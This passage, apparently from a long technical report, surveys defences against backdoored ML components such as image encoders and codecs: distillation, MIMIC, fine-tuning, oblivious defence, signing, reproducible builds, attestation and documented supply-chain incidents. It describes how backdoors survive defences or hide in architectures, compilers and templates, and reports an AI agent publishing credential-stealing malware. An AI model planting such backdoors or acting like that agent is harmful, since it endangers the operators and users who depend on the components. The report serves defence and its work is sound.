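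Han and colleagues also tested BASSL, an attack that plants the backdoor through the encoder's unlabelled training pictures. Across both attacks, average attack success fell from 80.59% to 12.07%, and accuracy fell by 4.88 points. The backdoor may account for little of the 28.53% attack success that remains for house numbers, because the baseline for an uncompromised encoder on that task was even higher in the original BadEncoder experiments.

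How much distillation weakens the attack depends on the student's starting point. After distillation, BadEncoder's average success rate was 27.5% when the student began as a copy of the suspect encoder, 15.3% when it was warmed up first, and 17.5% when it began with random parameters and no warm-up. The last student was slightly more accurate than the warmed-up one, so the warm-up may not be worth the effort with this teacher.

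Distillation weakens some backdoors much more than others. It reduced the success rate of the DRUPE attack from 76.68% to 11.37%, but that of BLTO, which adjusts its trigger to the way encoders learn, only from 52.45% to 40.95%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that distilling classifiers on clean data cut the success rate of ordinary triggers from about 99% to under 1%, but that a backdoor tied to patterns already common in clean pictures can survive.

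### Choosing which layers to copy

An overlapping team, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, developed a method called MIMIC, which gives some layers more weight than others. It always starts from a student with random parameters. For each layer l of the teacher, it estimates the mutual information m_l between that layer's output and the encoder's final features on clean pictures. The layer's weight is

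β_l = α₀ + α₁ · (m_l − average m) / (standard deviation of m)

where α₀ and α₁ are constants. The student g′ then learns from the teacher g by minimising

cosine distance( g(x), g′(x) ) + λ₁ · contrastive loss + λ₂ · Σ β_l ‖Q_l − Q′_l‖

Here Q_l and Q′_l are the two networks' attention maps at layer l, scaled to the same length. The contrastive loss, the usual training objective for such encoders, rewards similar features for altered versions of one picture and different features for different pictures. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

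A theorem in the paper shows that the mutual information never decreases from one layer to the next, which justifies giving later layers more weight. But the theorem holds for both clean and compromised networks, so it can't be used to separate useful knowledge from a backdoor. The evidence that the weighting helps comes from experiments. With only the first two terms, the student inherited the backdoor and the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time. This result matters to an operator who can query an encoder but not see its layers, because computing attention maps requires access to them.

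Han and colleagues gave MIMIC and seven older methods the same 2,000 clean images. The table shows how four of these eight methods performed against BadEncoder on six combinations of training data and task. Fine-pruning removes internal units that seem unnecessary for clean images, then fine-tunes the rest. Adversarial neuron pruning removes units that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances.

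| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.30% | 97.67% | 91.24%, 99.93% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17% | 17.54% | 5.00%, 33.77% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.64% | 20.99% | 5.58%, 63.36% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 69.29% | 32.49% | 12.43%, 75.93% |
| MIMIC | 76.77% | 8.14% | 0.75%, 18.05% |

MIMIC reduced BASSL's average attack success rate from 50.68% to 9.84%. When an attacker trained an encoder specifically to evade MIMIC, the attack succeeded only 33.29% of the time before MIMIC was applied and 11.88% afterward.

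MIMIC's average accuracy makes its results look better than they are. Accuracy rose by about seven points on the two house-number tasks but fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points on the other four. An untampered encoder scored only 57.01% on house numbers, so the gain there probably comes from extra training rather than removing a backdoor.

The paper also reports results for clean encoders, which matter most to an operator who suspects every encoder. After treatment, the three accuracies are 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%. They match the compromised encoders' results to the second decimal place, so the table may repeat those figures instead of reporting a separate test.

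### Why fine-tuning and pruning give uneven results

Fine-tuning on clean pictures mainly changes the parts of a network that those pictures use. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), fine-tuning suppresses triggers that cover the whole picture because they overlap heavily with features that ordinary inputs use. A small patch can depend on units that clean pictures leave idle, so fine-tuning may barely change those units. Pruning is meant to remove them, but it fails if the backdoor shares units with ordinary recognition or if the defender prunes the wrong ones.

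Results also depend on how the experimenters built the compromised model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned classifiers with the same kind of backdoor in two set-ups. In one, fine-tuning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 models. In the other, which used a different network design and a smaller share of poisoned pictures, it did so in one of eight. The problem also occurs outside image networks. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and pruning left much of the backdoor in a compromised retriever, a component that finds documents for a search system.

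Xu and colleagues also measured how much defences reduce the accuracy of a model without a working backdoor. For each compromised classifier, they trained a twin in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few for the attack to work, and applied the same defences to both. Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. The amount of clean data made a large difference. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

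Published figures for the accuracy lost to a defence can also be too low if the compromised models were undertrained. A configuration setting caused this for three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite. Fine-tuning completed the models' training, and the resulting rise in accuracy hid any loss from the defence. For one of these attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a distillation method raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points.

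Repairing a backdoor may take more information than detecting it. Han and colleagues trained encoders to ignore the patterns that DECREE recovered, but the BadEncoder attack still succeeded 78.10% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues, whose own purification method uses reference encoders, tried adjusting suspicious features until DeDe's reconstruction error fell. The attacks succeeded less often only as accuracy on clean pictures also fell, and at most 0.20% of triggered pictures regained their correct label.

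### Recovering an answer from other inputs

Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors, later helped develop a defence that works even against such backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The defence uses random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if you can calculate its answer at any input from its answers at random inputs.

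A linear function in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 99, is a simple case. Let the correct function be h(x) = 7x mod 100. For any u,

h(x) = h(u) + h(x − u) mod 100

The correct answer for x = 23 is 61, but suppose a backdoor makes the supplied model return 5 for that input alone. To avoid querying 23 directly, the defender draws a random number, say u = 58, and queries the model on 58 and on 23 − 58, which wraps around to 65. The model returns 6 and 55, which add up to 61.

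Each query by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever x the attacker chose. So if the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2ε, or 2% here. The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes a majority vote. With eleven repetitions, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in 100 million.

Real measurements don't wrap around, so x − u could fall outside the range of valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for linear functions of n numbers, when inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, meaning one without dents or holes:

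1. Draw a random point x₁ from the region.
2. Extend a straight line from the input x through x₁ to the region's edge, and draw a second point x₂ on it. The rule for drawing x₂ makes it evenly distributed over the region when considered by itself.
3. Ask the model about x₁ and x₂. If they lie at distances t₁ and t₂ from x, the answer at x is

   [ t₂ f(x₁) − t₁ f(x₂) ] / (t₂ − t₁)

4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

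If the model returns 32 at distance 6 and 38 at distance 9, for example, the line through those answers gives 20 at x.

Small errors grow in this calculation because x usually lies far from both points. By the theorem, if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct answers on all but a small share of inputs, the recovered answer is within δ of a clean reference function for every input, except with negligible probability. For n = 100, an error of 0.001 could therefore grow to 2. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples. A second version uses labelled examples to reduce the growth in error and prevent the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

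The guarantee requires no assumption about how the supplier hid the backdoor. The attacker may also choose the input, which the game of Christiano and colleagues does not allow. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can confirm by testing it on labelled examples. The defender must also know that the correct answers have the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions of yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from trusted labelled data.

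The method works only for structured tasks because the answers at other inputs must determine the answer at x. If any pattern of answers is possible, the other answers give no information about the answer at x. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender who queries the suspect model then does no better than one who trains a new model on a similar number of labelled examples.

Nobody has shown that recognising a cracked gear has a suitable structure, and real pictures are not spread evenly over all possible pixel values. A component that converts sensor readings into a temperature by a fixed weighted sum is a better candidate. The method would not help with the compromised random projection of Bogdanov and colleagues, because that component is linear and the calculation would reproduce its outputs exactly.

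### Hardening the classifier

An operator who can't change or query the component can still change the classifier. Wang and colleagues discuss this as a partial defense against their malicious decoder but did not test it. The decoder's pictures look right to a person, so a classifier robust to small changes would label them correctly.

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. Another approach limits how quickly the classifier's scores can change. If no category's score changes by more than L for each unit of change in the picture, and the correct category leads by M, the answer stays the same as long as

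size of the change < M / (2L)

Neither approach guarantees protection against larger changes. The malicious decoder changed colour photographs far more than the Carlini and Wagner attack did, partly because of blur, so a classifier would need a wide margin to tolerate its changes. Wang and colleagues expect hardening to protect against attackers who don't know the classifier's parameters, but warn that many hardened classifiers remain vulnerable to attackers who do.

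Randomly transforming a picture before classification, for example by shifting it slightly or adding noise, can disrupt a malicious decoder's carefully computed changes. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who anticipates the transformations can prepare a decoder whose changes survive them on average. A related technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this does not stop a backdoor in the model being smoothed, because the attacker can make the model wrong on all the nearby inputs too. Smoothing is better suited to protecting an honest classifier that receives slightly altered pictures from a malicious decoder.

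*SemPurify* (2026) goes further and rebuilds each picture with a public image generator, guided by a description of the picture's content and structure. The method needs no access to the classifier, but in the factory the generator might smooth away the crack that the classifier is supposed to find.

No form of hardening helps when the component has changed the content itself, as an encoder compromised by BadEncoder's method does.

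### Who can apply each defence

| Defence | What it requires | Can an operator with only the component's outputs apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and pruning | The component's parameters and clean inputs | No, the supplier or someone with the parameters must |
| Distillation and MIMIC | The outputs of the component's layers, clean inputs and a retrained classifier | No, the supplier or someone with the parameters must |
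| Oblivious defence | The input in question and queries at chosen inputs | No, someone who holds the raw inputs must |
| Classifier hardening | The classifier and labelled training data | Yes |
| Rebuilding pictures | The component's output pictures and an image generator | Yes, if the output is a picture |

A dishonest supplier could return the compromised codec unchanged, so the factory would gain little by asking it to fine-tune or distil the codec. An independent laboratory could do the work if the contract gave it the codec's parameters. However, the experiments with distillation and MIMIC concern feature extractors and classifiers, not codecs. The factory would then have to replace both the program in the camera and the one on the server, since either may contain the backdoor.

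## Verifying where a component came from and what is running

Whether the factory keeps its supplier's codec or installs one a laboratory has repaired, it needs to know that the camera and server are running the same files that were tested. A hash of the parameter file helps, but it doesn't cover the codec's architecture, code and settings, or the other software the codec relies on while it runs. Researchers have shown faults in all of these that a check on the parameters misses.

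### Faults that a check on the parameters misses

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a network's architecture, the arrangement of its operations, by adding a branch that does nothing until a trigger appears. Weight analysis misses this backdoor because it lies in how the operations are connected. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers reset a compromised network's parameters to random values and retrained it on clean pictures. The attack still worked 96.2% of the time, while the same treatment cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to below 2%. Distillation may not help either, because the student in Han and colleagues' method has the same architecture as the suspect encoder and would inherit the branch. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch that researchers had added.

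A compiler converts a finished network into fast code for a particular processor, which slightly changes the results of some calculations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that a network can be harmless when delivered but have a working backdoor after an unmodified compiler has processed it. Four backdoor detectors found nothing before compilation, and afterward the trigger worked every time. Both versions gave ordinary pictures the same labels, so an acceptance test would have missed the backdoor too. The factory should therefore inspect the compiled codec, although this is harder because compiled models often lack high-level information about the network's structure.

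Some components draw random numbers as they run. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault placed in the software that supplies those numbers to an image generator. The model file stays identical to the official release, so neither checking its hash nor scanning its parameters reveals the fault. A separate hardware source of random numbers removed the attacker's control in all the paper's tests. Those tests covered three image generators and no codecs, but a VAE codec that decodes from a random draw depends on the same kind of software.

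The fault can also lie in the templates, scripts and settings that prepare a model's input and format its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the final answers of fifteen deployed language and vision-language models by altering these parts, without changing the models themselves. Users can detect such a change by verifying the original publisher's signature on the whole package, but a signature on the parameters alone does not cover it. In the factory, the altered part could be a script that resizes or brightens each picture before the encoder receives it.

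### Listing every stage

An operator can check only the software they know about, so the first safeguard is an inventory. It also addresses the hidden program that Wang and colleagues described. An engineer can make the inventory by following one picture from the sensor to the label and listing every program that reads or changes it. In the factory, these would include the camera's own software, the encoder, the decoder, the function that shrinks pictures for the classifier, and the compiler and libraries each one uses. Each entry needs a file hash, a supplier and the names of the people who can change it.

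A list made from documents would omit a program that nobody ordered. The server can look for one by computing a hash of each picture as the decoder writes it and another as the classifier's software loads it. The two hashes should match unless a program altered the picture in between. Unlike the comparison of f(x) with f(g(x)), this check needs no raw inputs and produces no false alarms from compression. It can't detect tampering inside the decoder, and an attacker with full control of the server could falsify the hashes. The check mainly requires an engineer's time, both at setup and whenever somebody updates the system.

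A bill of materials is a supplier's version of the same list. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. These include the system's components, the flow of data between them and any preprocessing of the input. For each model, the supplier should give the producer, the version, a hash and any earlier model it derives from. The hash should use an algorithm approved by an authority such as NIST.

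The text's example of input preprocessing is a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, so a supplier might fill in that entry without thinking of a codec. A buyer should therefore ask about codecs and feature extractors by name. If whoever writes the bill has no access to a model's file, they should enter its hash as unknown. For an encoder that runs only inside another company's device, the hash could therefore be missing where the operator most needs it.

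A bill of materials records what its author declares, and a supplier who plants a backdoor will not declare it. The working group states that the document is not sufficient alone and should feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. A bill of materials is mainly useful after someone finds a backdoor. If the backdoor is in a public encoder, an operator with accurate bills of materials can find out in minutes which systems contain that encoder.

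Compliance with the G7 text is voluntary, whereas parallel obligations under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). For software in general, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued new *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making SBOMs part of legal compliance. Its duties to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most of the act applies from 11 December 2027 (Trent, *SBOMs Under Pressure*, 2026). A codec sold in the EU would probably fall under the act.

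### Signing the files

A digital signature lets an operator check who released a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a standard known as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works as follows:

1. The producer computes a hash of every file in the package, including settings and code as well as parameters, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
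2. The producer signs the manifest with a secret key. This can be a long-term key or a temporary one from Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.
3. The operator decides which identities to trust, and checks that one of them made the signature.
4. The operator computes the hashes again from the files on disk. If any differs from the manifest, the package fails.

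CoSAI advises operators to verify the files right after downloading them and again just before loading the model into memory. The second check matters in a factory, where a codec may sit on a server for months between restarts. The producer should also sign the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release.

If both sides do this, a website or reseller that passes the model on can't alter it unnoticed. But a dishonest supplier can still put a valid signature on a backdoored codec. An honest supplier can do the same if they built the codec on somebody else's compromised encoder. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

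Signatures can still make inspection more useful. Under CoSAI's scheme, anyone can attach a signed claim to a model, such as its score on a named test. An independent laboratory could sign a statement that it scanned files with particular hashes and found no trigger. The factory would then know that the result applies to the codec it has installed, although the result would be no more reliable than the scanner.

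Verifying a single file takes little computation, but verifying a long supply chain can take much more. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that dozens of parties contribute to some production models, so checking all their signatures can become a bottleneck. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. An installer that fetches a package of the right name from the wrong site could therefore receive a file validly signed by an unknown party, so the operator has to check the signer's identity as well as the signature.

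Adoption has begun with publishers. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, as it describes in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signed models. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account. *Case Study* (2025), by OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, reports that authors could keep using their usual upload tools. This signature shows which account uploaded the file, so how well it protects users depends on how secure that account is.

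There is much less evidence that users verify anything. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the dominant public site for sharing models. Developers referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in public code. The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in how 817 projects used the flagged models, and none included a check of the model's origin. The sample contains only projects that used flagged models, so it may miss more careful developers. Even so, the finding resembles Gu and colleagues' discovery of a hash mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo.

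### Rebuilding a component from its source

With a reproducible build, an outsider can repeat the steps that produced a file and get exactly the same bytes, so they don't have to trust the person who built it. Ordinary software has made great progress toward this. In continuous tests of Debian, a widely used operating system, more than 96% of packages come out identical.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether outsiders could do the same for language models. They studied quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Somebody other than the original developer usually does this, so the file that people run is not the one the developer signed. A verifier would repeat the conversion T and compare hashes:

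Q′ = T(original parameters, recipe, calibration data, other files; build environment)

accept if hash(Q′) = hash(Q)

Liu and Tsai's standard for an independent rebuild requires a full record of the environment in which the published file was built, including the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings. None of the 198 popular Hugging Face repositories they examined had a full record, so none met the standard. The file format has no field for this information.

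The files were often reproducible with enough information. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, but the published information was not enough for any of the 4-bit versions. When they also supplied a rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, seven of the eight files matched byte for byte on one type of processor and five on another. One compiler setting made the results agree across all the platforms they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. Better records would therefore solve much of the reproducibility problem with little downside.

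An exact match is important because, if honest rebuilds differ slightly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences that could hide tampering. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the parameters could go undetected this way, which would be 20,000 parameters in a codec with ten million. Their statistical test also did not detect a targeted change to one part of a model.

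A verifier who can't rebuild everything can check a random sample of pieces. As with random tests for a rare trigger, finding at least one of m altered pieces among N with 95% probability takes about 3N/m checks. If 100 of 100,000 pieces were altered, the verifier would need roughly 3,000 checks. If only a few were altered, the verifier would need to check almost every piece.

Rebuilding a file shows that it was produced faithfully from its source. If the original parameters contain a backdoor, a correct conversion will reproduce it, and the hashes will match. To check the training as well, the factory would need the supplier's pictures, code, computing environment and random numbers, along with enough hardware to repeat the work. It would need the random numbers because Goldwasser and colleagues described white-box backdoors that can be planted by tampering with them. Few suppliers would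 hand over all of this. The factory could more realistically ask for a reproducible conversion from the trained codec to the version that runs in the camera, which would rule out tampering by whoever prepared that version.

### Checking the component while it runs

Signatures and rebuilds apply to files in storage. Somebody with access to the camera could install different software after the check, and the codes would keep arriving at the server as before. Hardware attestation addresses this with a processor that measures the software it loads and holds a secret key that the software can't read. The factory's server could use it in three steps:

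1. Send the camera a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
2. Receive a reply that contains this number and a hash of the software the camera has loaded, signed by the processor.
3. Check the signature against the processor manufacturer's certificate, and compare the hash with the one on the inventory.

The factory carries out the check but has to trust the manufacturer. It also needs cameras with suitable processors, so it may have to replace its current ones, and it must approve a new hash after every update. Attestation covers only what the processor measures, so if the hash leaves out a settings file or the library that supplies random numbers, the check will miss a fault there. A security flaw in the processor could also make the attestation unreliable.

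Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust the processor. The supplier first publishes a commitment K, a short value that fixes the encoder's parameters θ without revealing them. With each code c, the camera sends a hash h of the original picture and a proof that it holds values θ and x for which

K = commit(θ), h = hash(x) and c = e_θ(x)

where e_θ is the encoder with those parameters. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge version reveals neither the picture nor the parameters. The method therefore suits a supplier who treats the parameters as a trade secret and an operator who may not see the inputs.

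The main obstacle is the computation needed to make a proof, which is usually many times more than running the network takes. Checking a proof is comparatively quick. A small camera is unlikely to be able to make proofs for 10,000 pictures a day. The factory could request proofs for a random sample, but if a device misbehaved on one picture in 100,000, the sample would rarely include that picture. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the supplier has to convert the network first, and the factory should test the converted version rather than the original.

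A dishonest device could also use a different picture from the one the sensor took, because the proof shows only that the code came from some picture with hash h. To prevent this, the sensor itself would have to sign the hash before any other software handled the picture.

Neither method shows that the approved encoder behaves well. If a backdoored encoder gives a cracked gear the features of a sound one, it has still computed c = e_θ(x) correctly, and the attestation or proof will be valid. These methods do give assurance that the component now in use is the one that was tested earlier. The TrojAI researchers recommend several layers of defence, and the factory would still benefit from obtaining a sample of raw inputs to test the encoder.

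### Incidents so far

Attackers have repeatedly hidden ordinary malicious code in models and the packages around them. In December 2022, somebody hijacked a package used by preview versions of PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, allowing the theft of users' login keys. In February 2024, malware turned up in models on Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues list both cases. Later in 2024, users of another AI library installed a compromised release that mined cryptocurrency on their machines.

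On 31 October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that many supposed copies of the language model Qwen2 on Hugging Face ran cryptocurrency miners. One of the most popular contained no neural network. On 24 November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose files stole login details. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and the security company that found them saw no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face's scanners had given no warning about one of the fakes.

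A case three days later combined hidden code with a poisoned template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which do not show that the malware ran. In the main campaign, the attacker first published files with dormant malware and later changed the template so that the model would print a command to unpack it. An operator who had checked the first version and accepted updates automatically would have received the second. Recording the hash of the approved version and refusing any other would have prevented that.

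Verifying the publisher's identity should have exposed the fake Qwen2 and Llama models, because neither came from the company whose name it used. It would not help against an attacker who publishes malware under their own name. Attackers also target the sites that host models. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that it had been hit by an attack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*). If an intruder takes over a site, a signature the producer made before upload still protects users, but one made by the site may not.

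Scanners flag far more models than have been confirmed as attacks. One model flagged in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner flagged it because loading its file could run arbitrary code. That is a reason to switch to a safer file format, but it doesn't mean the file contains malicious code. Scanning also varies between sites. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented measures, which look for malware, unsafe files and leaked passwords or keys.

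None of the malicious models and packages described above relied on a backdoor in learned parameters, and TrojAI's tests of public models found no coordinated attacks. Official reporting has confirmed that attackers already poison training data, which could plant a backdoor, but this does not show that any deployed component contains a working one.

The closest cases lie outside the parameters or seem to be accidents. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a commercial scanner, raised about 352,000 findings of all kinds across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Some were suspected backdoors in a model's architecture, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the site's most popular models and found natural triggers (patterns that changed a model's answer only after compilation) in 31. They had no evidence that anyone had planted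 these triggers.

This lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a backdoor in an encoder's parameters shows up only as an occasional wrong answer. Unlike malware, it leaves no code for a scanner to recognise or network traffic for an administrator to trace, and the scans that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files do not test for it.
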